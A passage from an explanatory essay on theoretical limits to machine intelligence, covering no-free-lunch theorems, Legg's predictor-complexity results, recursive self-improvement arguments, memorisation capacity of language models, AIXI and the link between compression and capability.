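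Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave Chollet a less technical version of the same answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that human brains work much better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments, including many that natural selection did not prepare them for. People can function on the Moon because it is similar enough to Earth for their past experience to still be useful. Yudkowsky accepts that they would do badly in a universe whose future had no compactly describable relation to its past, but nobody is trying to build an AI for that universe. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and says that using it to argue for limits on AI is "not a promising sign".

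### Simplicity in data and in networks

These replies assume that real problems tend to be simple. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained classifiers to compress the labels of real datasets. Each classifier predicts the labels from the inputs, and the compressed length is its total log loss plus the number of bits needed to describe the classifier.

For example, listing the labels of 50,000 photographs in ten equally common categories takes about 166,000 bits. Suppose a classifier has a log loss of 0.5 bits per photograph and takes 60,000 bits to describe. Encoding the labels with it takes about 25,000 bits, plus 60,000 for the classifier itself. The total of 85,000 bits is roughly half the length of the list. Random labels could almost never be compressed by nearly that much.

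Goldblum and colleagues did this with two standard collections of small photographs and a range of tabular datasets. In most cases, the code was much shorter than a plain list of the labels, so they could rule out random labels with extremely high confidence. But datasets that researchers keep and share are probably easier to learn than average, since people tend to lose interest in data that nobody can predict. The results are therefore strong evidence that many useful problems have structure, but weaker evidence about problems that people have tried to learn and given up on.

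One learner can handle many kinds of problem only if their structure is similar enough. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables of data such as advertising clicks and airline delays. These networks combine information from neighboring pixels, but here each pixel was a column of the table, so neighboring pixels had no special connection. The networks still performed well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy on new data.

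LeCun imagines a similar mismatch in his interview. Suppose a surgeon cut someone's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibers in a random order. LeCun is sure the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbors, but signals from neighboring points in the world would now arrive at neurons that are far apart.

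If LeCun is right, human vision is specialized. But writing down the new order of the fibers takes only about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, so scrambling the signals makes them hardly less compressible. A learner with more flexible wiring could work out which fibers belong together, because neighboring points in a scene usually look alike. So a machine might solve this problem even if people would fail at it. The convolutional networks' success with tables doesn't show that LeCun is wrong about the cortex, since predicting airline delays from a table is much easier than learning to see.

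Goldblum and colleagues also found that language models favor simple patterns. They built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. They then measured the probability that different versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does in Solomonoff induction. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favored simple sequences more strongly than much smaller ones.

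GPT-3 could have learned this bias towards simplicity from its training text. So the experimenters also generated ten-symbol strings with untrained copies of a smaller model, GPT-2, whose parameters were set at random. Repetitive strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 came up far more often than they would by chance. Trained copies produced them even more often. Some of the bias therefore comes from the design of the network.

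Data can have a short description without a learner being able to find the pattern, as with the output of a good pseudorandom generator. Goldblum and colleagues accept that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot carry out many simple algorithms because they do limited computation for each input. A bias towards simplicity helps to explain why one learner can handle many different problems, but the learner will still fail on some simple ones.

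### What the theorems still rule out

Goldblum and colleagues dispute a common reading of the theorems, that a human expert has to choose the right method for each problem. They argue that a computer can make the choice by testing each method on data held back from training. Suppose it tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the one with the best score. With over 99% probability, that model's error rate on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

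This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, because the guarantee doesn't imply that any of the models will be good. If there were two categories and the labels were random, even the best of the 100 million models would get only about 52% of the examples right, by luck. A model that gets 95% right is therefore very strong evidence that the labels have a pattern.

In *What Is Important About the No Free Lunch Theorems?* (2021), Wolpert stresses what the theorems imply for people who make no assumption about which problems they will meet. He does not rest the theorems' importance on the idea that all problems are equally likely. Without an assumption about which problems they will meet, people have no reason to keep the model with the best score on held-out data. Keeping the model with the worst score would work just as well, because for every problem where the first choice does better, there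 is another where the second does. Everyone keeps the model with the best score, and Wolpert says that nobody has formally stated the assumption that justifies doing so.

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue more narrowly that the theorems are a problem for learning algorithms that are supposed to work from data alone. Many standard algorithms also need a model, a set of assumptions that the user supplies for the task. Learning theory can show that such an algorithm does well relative to its model, but the user still has to choose a suitable model.

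So a designer can't prove from mathematics alone that a machine will be good at every task it meets. The machine's inductive biases have to suit the world, and we can find out only from experience whether they do. The same is true of the biases people inherit from evolution.

### The word "general" and what engineers can build

LeCun objects to the word "general", but he still expects machines to become as capable as people. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he hates the term AGI but believes human-level machine intelligence is possible. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and notes that most people would call such a machine an AGI.

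Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, many of which only require a machine to match people. If the no-free-lunch theorems ruled out a machine with human-level ability at every task, they would rule out this goal too.

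Chollet's argument makes a claim about what can happen, but the theorems don't support it. A self-improving machine would only need to get better at designing AI systems in the actual world, where designs that have worked before usually keep working, rather than beat chance on all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that specialists will beat generalists in practice. They argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They don't expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically for the first task, as evidence of what specialisation can achieve.

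The energy argument works only if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of energy to learn from scratch, but 80 of those units go towards skills that all ten require, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist would need 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. With more tasks, the generalist's average energy use per task would fall towards 20 units. It would still run out of energy if the number of tasks were infinite, but nobody needs a machine to learn infinitely many tasks.

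Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. It can also hurt performance when they compete for the same parts of a network. They accept that a single system could avoid this by sending tasks to different specialised parts, as some large language models already do. This is a big concession because people who want to build an AGI mostly care about what the whole system can do. A hospital, for example, can treat both broken legs and heart disease without anyone on its staff being an expert in both.

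*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests a better argument for sceptics than the no-free-lunch theorems, which it dismisses as uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that does well in every environment. The post asks whether making intelligence more general might still be very hard in practice, and cites the blind spots of human institutions as a possible symptom. How hard it is depends on how much the skills that real tasks require overlap, and the history of machine learning suggests that they overlap a good deal. Goldblum and colleagues note that engineers once wrote separate kinds of program for images, text and tables, and that transformers can now handle all three.

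## The argument that a mind must be as complex as what it predicts

No learner can do well on every possible problem, but most of those problems have no pattern to learn. A designer might settle for a machine that can learn every pattern up to some level of complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that such a machine's own Kolmogorov complexity must be at least about that level. Others have drawn much bigger conclusions from the same mathematics, including that no AI could ever improve itself.

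### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Legg's predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next bit. A predictor can be any program that always gives an answer, and it has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake.

Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. We can defeat it with a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess. It starts by guessing 0, so the first bit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the second bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0, and the third bit is 1. The predictor gets every bit wrong, even though the sequence simply alternates between 1 and 0.

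A predictor that copies the bit from two places back would learn that sequence almost immediately. But if its first two guesses are 0 and we always make the next bit the opposite of its guess, the sequence begins 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. This method works against any predictor and is much the same as the one Putnam used.

Legg's theorem follows from a bound on the complexity of the defeating sequence. A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a loop that flips each guess. If the loop takes 200 bits, a 10,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must be longer than n − 200 bits. The loop's length depends on the programming language but not on the predictor.

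A sequence like this could arise in practice if someone ran a copy of the predictor and acted to make its predictions wrong. A trader who had stolen a rival's trading program could run it before each trade and exploit its mistakes. The trader would need enough computing power to run the copy, so a predictor that uses far more computing power than its opponents have is fairly safe from this.

### What the extra length contains

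Predictors of about the minimum length do exist. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, Legg's version works like this:

1. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. The predictor contains this number.
2. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed at least k + 1 bits.
3. It finds one whose first k bits match the sequence so far, and guesses that program's next bit.

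Once k is large enough, only programs that print forever get that far, and one of them prints the real sequence. The predictor makes no more mistakes once the sequence has ruled out the others. Without h, it could not determine when to stop waiting for slow programs.

For n = 1,000, writing down h takes up to about 1,021 bits, so h can account for much of the predictor's length. It contains information about which programs run forever but none about weather or people, and watching the sequence would not reveal it.

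Legg also proves that a short predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion coin tosses and continues with 0s forever. One that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats a block, even a block of a billion random bits. So a mind does not generally have to be as complex as what it predicts. Legg's minimum applies only to a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

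The sequences that require a long predictor are also practically impossible to compute. Legg describes a short program that can learn any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those that match the sequence so far, and predicts the next bit given by the first of them in a fixed order. It fails only on sequences whose bits keep exceeding the limit of 2ⁿ steps, however far the sequence continues. For the 500th bit, that limit is more than 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

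This program is too slow to use. After 20 bits, one guess can take about 4 trillion steps, and after 100 bits, 6 × 10⁶⁰. Real predictors have to be far faster, so they miss patterns that this one would eventually find. Legg points out that his theorem has a counterpart for running time. Flipping a predictor's guess takes almost no time, so a predictor that takes a second per guess will fail on some sequence that takes little more than a second per bit to produce. For practical machines, this limit on speed matters much more than the limit on length.

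### Where proof gives out

Legg shows that engineers cannot prove that a predictor works if its generality exceeds a modest level. He adapts Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, for any sound formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L.

The proof resembles the proof that no program can compute K, except that the program here searches through proofs. Suppose a program of about 1,000 bits searches the system's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above 1,100 bits, and prints the string if it finds one. No program that short can print such a string, so the system contains no proof of this kind, even though nearly all strings of 2,000 bits are that complex.

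Legg's search program instead looks for a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and prints the predictor if it finds one. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, but by Legg's theorem the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that, with a reasonable choice of formal system and programming language, such proofs stop existing when n is around 1,000.

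For n = 5,000, someone could write a version of the three-step predictor for every possible value of h. At least one version would work, but no proof in the system could identify it. Legg infers that research on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Engineers already choose between AI models largely by testing them on new data. A predictor can work without a proof that it does, and nobody has proved that human reasoning is reliable either.

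### Whether a program can write a better program

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which could design a better one still. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an argument by a Twitter user that this is impossible. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information, and notes that every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

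1. A more intelligent program must have a higher complexity than a less intelligent one.
2. No program can write a program more complex than itself.
3. Therefore, no program can write a more intelligent program.

The second step is nearly right for a program that receives no input and uses no random numbers. If program P prints program Q, then "run P, then run what it prints" describes what Q does, so Q can be more complex than P by only a small constant. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates evolution among 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, it is no more complex than that program.

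But the first step is false. Suppose we add the results of 20,000 coin tosses to a good weather forecasting program, one for each day of the next 55 years, and make it forecast snow whenever that day's toss was heads. The program becomes about 20,000 bits more complex and much worse at forecasting. A second program that deleted the list would make the forecaster both simpler and more accurate.

Legg's theorem doesn't support this step. It implies that a predictor needs a certain complexity to have one kind of generality, but that complexity doesn't guarantee the generality. Yudkowsky calls the corresponding inference about the halting problem a non sequitur. He would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine could solve the halting problem even for all machines with up to 50 states.

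The argument looks stronger if the AI is already the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. In that case, any better predictor must be at least as complex, and might be too complex for the AI to write. But engineers do not write the shortest possible programs, and by Chaitin's theorem, they couldn't prove that a program was the shortest possible if it was beyond a modest length.

A program can also get better without getting longer. Legg's short predictor, which tries every program, never changes its own code, but it can learn more and more as the sequence continues. AlphaZero, which learned games by playing against itself, is a more practical example. An instruction to train for ten million games is only about 27 bits longer than one to train for a thousand, but it would produce a far stronger player. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so it doesn't measure the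 improvement when an AI rewrites its code to do the same work a hundred times faster.

Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case, in which a 400-bit program simulates a whole universe where intelligent life evolves and builds a civilisation spanning galaxies. The civilisation and everything it has learned still have a complexity of only 400 bits. By this measure, the programmer is far more complex than the civilisation, despite being much less powerful.

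Real AI systems also take in information from the world. A one-megabyte program that records an hour of video at five megabits a second takes in 18 billion bits, more than 2,000 times its own length. Much of that is noise, but the program can keep whatever improves its predictions. Children also learn from the world, since the human genome is far too short to list everything an adult knows.

Yudkowsky accepts that a limit remains. A self-improving mind with no sensory input should never be able to work out, for example, the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before it stops. He doesn't think looking at the stars would help, so people have the same limit.

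### Facts that nobody can deduce

Self-improvement also cannot replace missing evidence. If someone picks a ten-digit number at random and hides it, a superintelligence with no clues has one chance in ten billion of guessing it. To know such a number, an agent has to observe it and then either store it or know where to look it up.

Many ordinary facts are almost as arbitrary. Bojie Li gives the example of the year an institution opened in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, specifying the right one takes about nine bits. Li argues that newer language models can fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters but have no comparable way to shrink facts like these.

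Li tested this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, including founding years and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The main comparison covered 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. After adjusting for size, scores rose by only 0.13 percentage points for each later month of release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If scores had followed the trend in general ability per parameter, they would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Li had removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably exaggerates the link between size and score. But removing those questions doesn't explain why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

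Other researchers have measured storage directly by training models on random data, which a model can only memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using a trained model's predictions. The saving over 704 bits per string is the amount the model has memorised.

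As the number of strings grew, this amount rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Across models, the average was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and only 3.8 with 32-bit parameters.

Figures from other experiments vary with the task and the training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that capacity doubled when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training instead of 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure for random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could recall all of a set of random facts, each linking two entities by a relation.

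| Experiment | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, in sets of 1,560 or more | 2.0 to 2.2 |

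Basareh and colleagues also report that the width of the smallest suitable network grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This does not get around the limit, because each entity had its own row in a table of parameters, and that table grew with the number of entities. For 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits, the table had about 316,000 parameters, while the rest of the network needed only 4,617. They acknowledge that the number of bits per parameter levels off once the table is included.

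Smaller networks were enough when the facts had some structure. For example, if every fact like "A is B's sibling" came with "B is A's sibling", a network could infer one from the other.

All these experiments used small models. If the figures for well-trained models also hold for large ones, a model with a trillion parameters could store roughly 250 to 440 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even seven billion parameters, at two bits each, could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Limited capacity may even help a model learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to generalise once the data exceeded their capacity, possibly because a model with no room to memorise each example has to find what the examples have in common.

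A model can also look facts up. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, but that a model with access to an external store has no such limit. A 20-terabyte hard drive holds 160 trillion bits. People already get around the limits of their own memory with libraries and notebooks.

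An agent that has to know arbitrary facts without looking them up must be as complex as those facts. A million unrelated founding years take about nine million bits, so a complete description of a model that can recite them all can't be much shorter than that. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a general version in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They show that any complete description of an AI's behavior must be at least about as long as the average complexity of a correct answer given the question, minus the average surprisal of correct answers under the AI's predictions.

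Suzuki and Wang conclude that nobody can give a short and completely faithful explanation of an AI that performs well in a complex environment. The minimum length of such an explanation can be low, though. If correct answers have an average complexity of 5,000 bits and the AI's average surprise is 1,000 bits, the minimum is only about 4,000 bits, or about 80 words of plain text. It is high only if the answers contain a lot of information that the AI can predict but that no short program could work out from the question. They recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behavior that matter for its use.

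### An agent smaller than its world

An agent that could store everything about its surroundings would have to be at least as big as they are, which is impossible for an agent that is part of them. Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, where an agent would be a finite patch of cells on an infinite grid. The size of the patch limits what the agent can remember and compute, so there are always some behaviors it cannot produce.

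The big world hypothesis, as some AI researchers call it, is that the world is always bigger than the agent. They infer from it that an agent should keep learning instead of settling on fixed behavior. For example, a courier with room for only one page of maps would do better to draw a street map of each city on arrival, erasing the last one, than to carry a map of the whole country that shows no streets.

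Lewandowski and colleagues try to make this precise with a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior).

An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero on interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help describe its future. A high score requires behavior that is complex but follows from what came before. An agent's capacity provably limits its maximum interactivity, and extra capacity raises that limit.

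Since nobody can compute K, they also define a practical version that compares two predictors of the agent's future behavior. One keeps learning and the other stays frozen, and the score is how much better the first one does. They prove that if an agent trying to maximise this score stops learning, it scores lower than it could have. But this follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning cannot beat a frozen copy of itself. An agent with a different goal might do well with a fixed rule, as a thermostat does.

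In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, agents observed only their own actions and tried to keep their interactivity high. Standard deep nonlinear networks failed, while simpler linear networks succeeded and did better as they grew deeper. That may be a problem for current training methods if the interactivity score measures something that matters for other tasks, which they admit is speculative. Their theory doesn't set a ceiling at the human level, since a larger agent can always use its extra capacity.

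## The case that the world compresses well and that compression yields intelligence

A larger agent gains from its extra capacity only if its world has more regularities for it to find. Many AI researchers think the real world has plenty, and that finding them is most of what intelligence consists of. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about large language models, calls it a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. The full argument goes roughly like this:

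1. A good predictor is a good compressor, because log loss equals code length.
2. The best possible agent would be the best possible predictor with a planner attached.
3. Training a language model to predict the next token pushes it towards that predictor, as far as its computing power allows.
4. Models that compress better have also turned out to be more capable.
5. Progress should therefore continue until models run out of regularities or of computing power, and there is no reason to expect that to happen at the human level.

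### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a description of the best possible agent. AIXI receives observations and rewards, chooses actions, and treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It gives each environment a weight in the same way as Solomonoff induction.
2. For every possible plan, it calculates the expected total reward, averaged over all environments by weight.
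3. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the calculation with the new observation and reward.

Suppose a machine has two levers and only two hypotheses about it remain. The left lever pays $1 a pull under both. The right lever pays nothing under a 10-bit hypothesis and $3 a pull under a 13-bit one, so the odds are 8 to 1 that it pays nothing. With one pull left, the right lever is worth 1/9 × $3, or 33 cents, and AIXI pulls the left one. With 100 pulls left, trying the right lever once and then sticking with the better lever is worth

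8/9 × $99 + 1/9 × $300 ≈ $121,

compared with $100 for the left lever alone. AIXI therefore explores when the information is worth more than it costs, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into the measure known as universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. K(μ) is that environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

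Almost by definition, no agent can score higher on this average than AIXI, because AIXI chooses the actions that maximise it. An agent built for one particular environment can still beat AIXI there. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, adds that AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. The guarantee extends to environments that keep changing or that contain people, provided a computer could in principle simulate them. Unless physics is uncomputable, that includes the organisms and societies that Landgrebe and Smith call complex.

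But nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because both depend on K. AIXI would also have to work out what every program does, including programs that run forever without producing anything. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it to keep improving at a steady rate.

AIXI also cannot model a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable environments and a world containing an AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent extension of the theory that addresses this problem. They also accept that the choice of programming language, which affects all the weights, may matter in practice.

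So intelligence in this sense has an upper limit that no computer can reach. We cannot tell from the theory how close a computer could get.

### Training on text as approximate compression

Genewein and colleagues argue that training a very large language model to predict internet text approximates this ideal of universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale.

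The earlier example of the 20% and 80% coins shows why this might work. Suppose engineers train a network on millions of unlabeled sequences of tosses, half from each coin. The network gets the lowest log loss if it starts with a forecast of 0.5 and updates it after each toss. Training rewards the network for learning this rule, even though nobody programs it in.

If the training sequences came from all possible programs, with short programs more common, Solomonoff induction would give the predictions with the lowest loss. Internet text comes from sources as varied as chess clubs, tax offices and physics departments. A network that predicts all of it well needs a fairly general way of working out what kind of source produced the text.

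A predictor still needs a planner to become an agent. Genewein and colleagues leave open to what extent today's AI agents already have one. They describe the theoretical arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive", and note that current models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction. A model reaches the lowest possible loss by matching the distribution of its training data, and that goal does not in itself favor shorter programs. They accept that a network might learn to favor shorter programs anyway, but they deny that a low loss is evidence of this.

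To test this, they ran 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits generated by small programs. They compared each model's log loss with that of a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that mixes many hypotheses and gives this code a weight of one-tenth can never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model trailed by more than that, with the best 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

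The choice of one-tenth makes the test stricter than the theory requires, because Solomonoff induction would also trail the simple code by a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the code's program and could easily exceed 3.32 bits. The results over 256 digits count more against the models. The three best settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as would a mixture that gave the code a lower weight, but others kept falling further behind, which a true mixture would not do. These models were fairly small, and Zenil and colleagues think the newest systems, which also build and test explicit programs, are better candidates for this kind of reasoning.

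### A text model compresses pictures and speech

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) present the best-known evidence that language models are general compressors. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small grayscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech into chunks of 2,048 bytes. A language model predicted each chunk piece by piece, and arithmetic coding used those predictions to compress the data. The largest model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on text.

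The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard image format, FLAC is a standard audio format, and gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors. All four could use the whole file, not just one chunk at a time.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Speech | Images | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 36.4 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
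| PNG | 42.9 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 30.9 | 61.9 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 228.2 | 215.8 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) It could not compress random data, as the counting argument implies. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that Chinchilla's training text included much image or audio data, so the model must have learned the patterns from the earlier part of each chunk. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Some of what Chinchilla learned from a much wider range of text therefore carried over to images and speech.

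In theory, a compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a file makes the compressed version only slightly longer, that letter was likely to come next. But when Delétang and colleagues used gzip to complete half-finished images, the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. One reason is that gzip saves space by matching whole repeated strings, so its file sizes are a poor guide to the next single byte. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes a general pattern in which language models make competitive compressors but predictors built from ordinary compressors are relatively poor.

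### Counting the size of the compressor

These percentages leave out the size of the compressor. A program that already contained all of Wikipedia could compress it to almost nothing, so a fair total must include everything needed to recover the data. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Delétang and colleagues calculate that, with the model included, Chinchilla's compressed version of one gigabyte of Wikipedia is 140 times larger than the original.

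This objection depends on how much data is being compressed. Chinchilla saves about 0.147 bytes per byte of text compared with LZMA2, so if that rate held, the savings would offset the model's own size after about 950 gigabytes. Small models can reach that point with much less data. The transformer with 3.2 million parameters takes up only 6.4 megabytes, and it compresses Wikipedia to 17.7% of its original size, including the model, compared with 23.0% for LZMA2.

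The sender can also avoid sending the model. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the network's poor predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their networks on that batch in exactly the same way. They repeat this for every batch, so the receiver ends up with the trained model too. The total transmitted length is the length of the training program, which is small, plus the log loss on each batch before the networks train on it. Delétang and colleagues note that this method gives large networks much better totals, but they did not use it because it takes so much computation.

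Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence partly by the size of a system's description. On his account, a system memorises a subject if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and knows the subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number. For example, a table of products up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and does not include 101 × 101, while the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for any two numbers.

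### Compression and test scores

A model that compresses text well might still be bad at everything else. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, checked this with 31 publicly available models and 12 tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They collected recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode them.

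Average test scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and models' scores were typically about three percentage points off the line. The relationship was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of code with scores on general knowledge tests. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics result because those models showed signs of training on some of the test questions. *Information Capacity* (2025), which scores models by how efficiently they compress text, likewise finds that the ranking of models changes with the kind of text.

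The straight-line relationship no longer held for programming when newer models were tested. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing and explaining code in several languages. They first gave every model a little extra training on how to format its answers, so that poor formatting would not count as a lack of ability. Compression still tracked ability closely, with a correlation of −0.956, but the logarithm of the score followed a straight line, rather than the score itself. Over the range they tested, equal gains in compression therefore went with larger and larger gains in ability. For example, if saving a tenth of a bit per character raises a score from 10 to 20, saving another tenth raises it from 20 to 40. The curve has to flatten before the score reaches 100.

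A correlation of this kind does not show that better compression causes greater ability. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, larger models with more training might improve at both compression and tests for separate reasons. Comparing models within one family doesn't settle whether they do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found no signs that compression and test performance diverge in six Pythia models, but it notes that six models are also too few to show that the two are correlated.

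Zenil and colleagues report stronger evidence, from a system that compresses well without being able to generalize. Context-tree weighting, a classical compression method, encoded the next bit of their test sequences far better than a transformer did. But it was no better at continuing the patterns outside the range of the training data, or at identifying the exact rule behind them. Skill at compressing one narrow kind of data is therefore not enough for general intelligence. Supporters of the compression view can reply that they never thought it was, and that the variety of the data forces a model to become general.

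### Asking models for the short description itself

A language model compresses by assigning probabilities, and it never has to state the pattern it has found. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the pattern by writing the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. One example is a list of 74 numbers, in which 22 arbitrary numbers are followed mostly by regular runs such as 110, 113, 116. The list takes 592 bits uncompressed. Gzip saves nothing, a language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits, and a program that describes the runs needs only 320.

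The models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 45% of artificial sequences that followed simple rules, and for 54% of short pieces of Wikipedia. Its correct programs for Wikipedia were on average almost twice as long as gzip's output. Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of correct programs for real data and found that more than 95% simply contained the data. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a million artificial examples. It then wrote correct programs for 92.5% of the artificial sequences but almost none of the real ones. Its programs for the artificial sequences were about half as long as gzip's output.

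The real sequences were only 128 bytes long, and many may have had no shorter program. The failures on artificial sequences are better evidence of a weakness, but the models date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test does show that a model can be an excellent compressor through its predictions and still be unable to write down rules that would compress the data.

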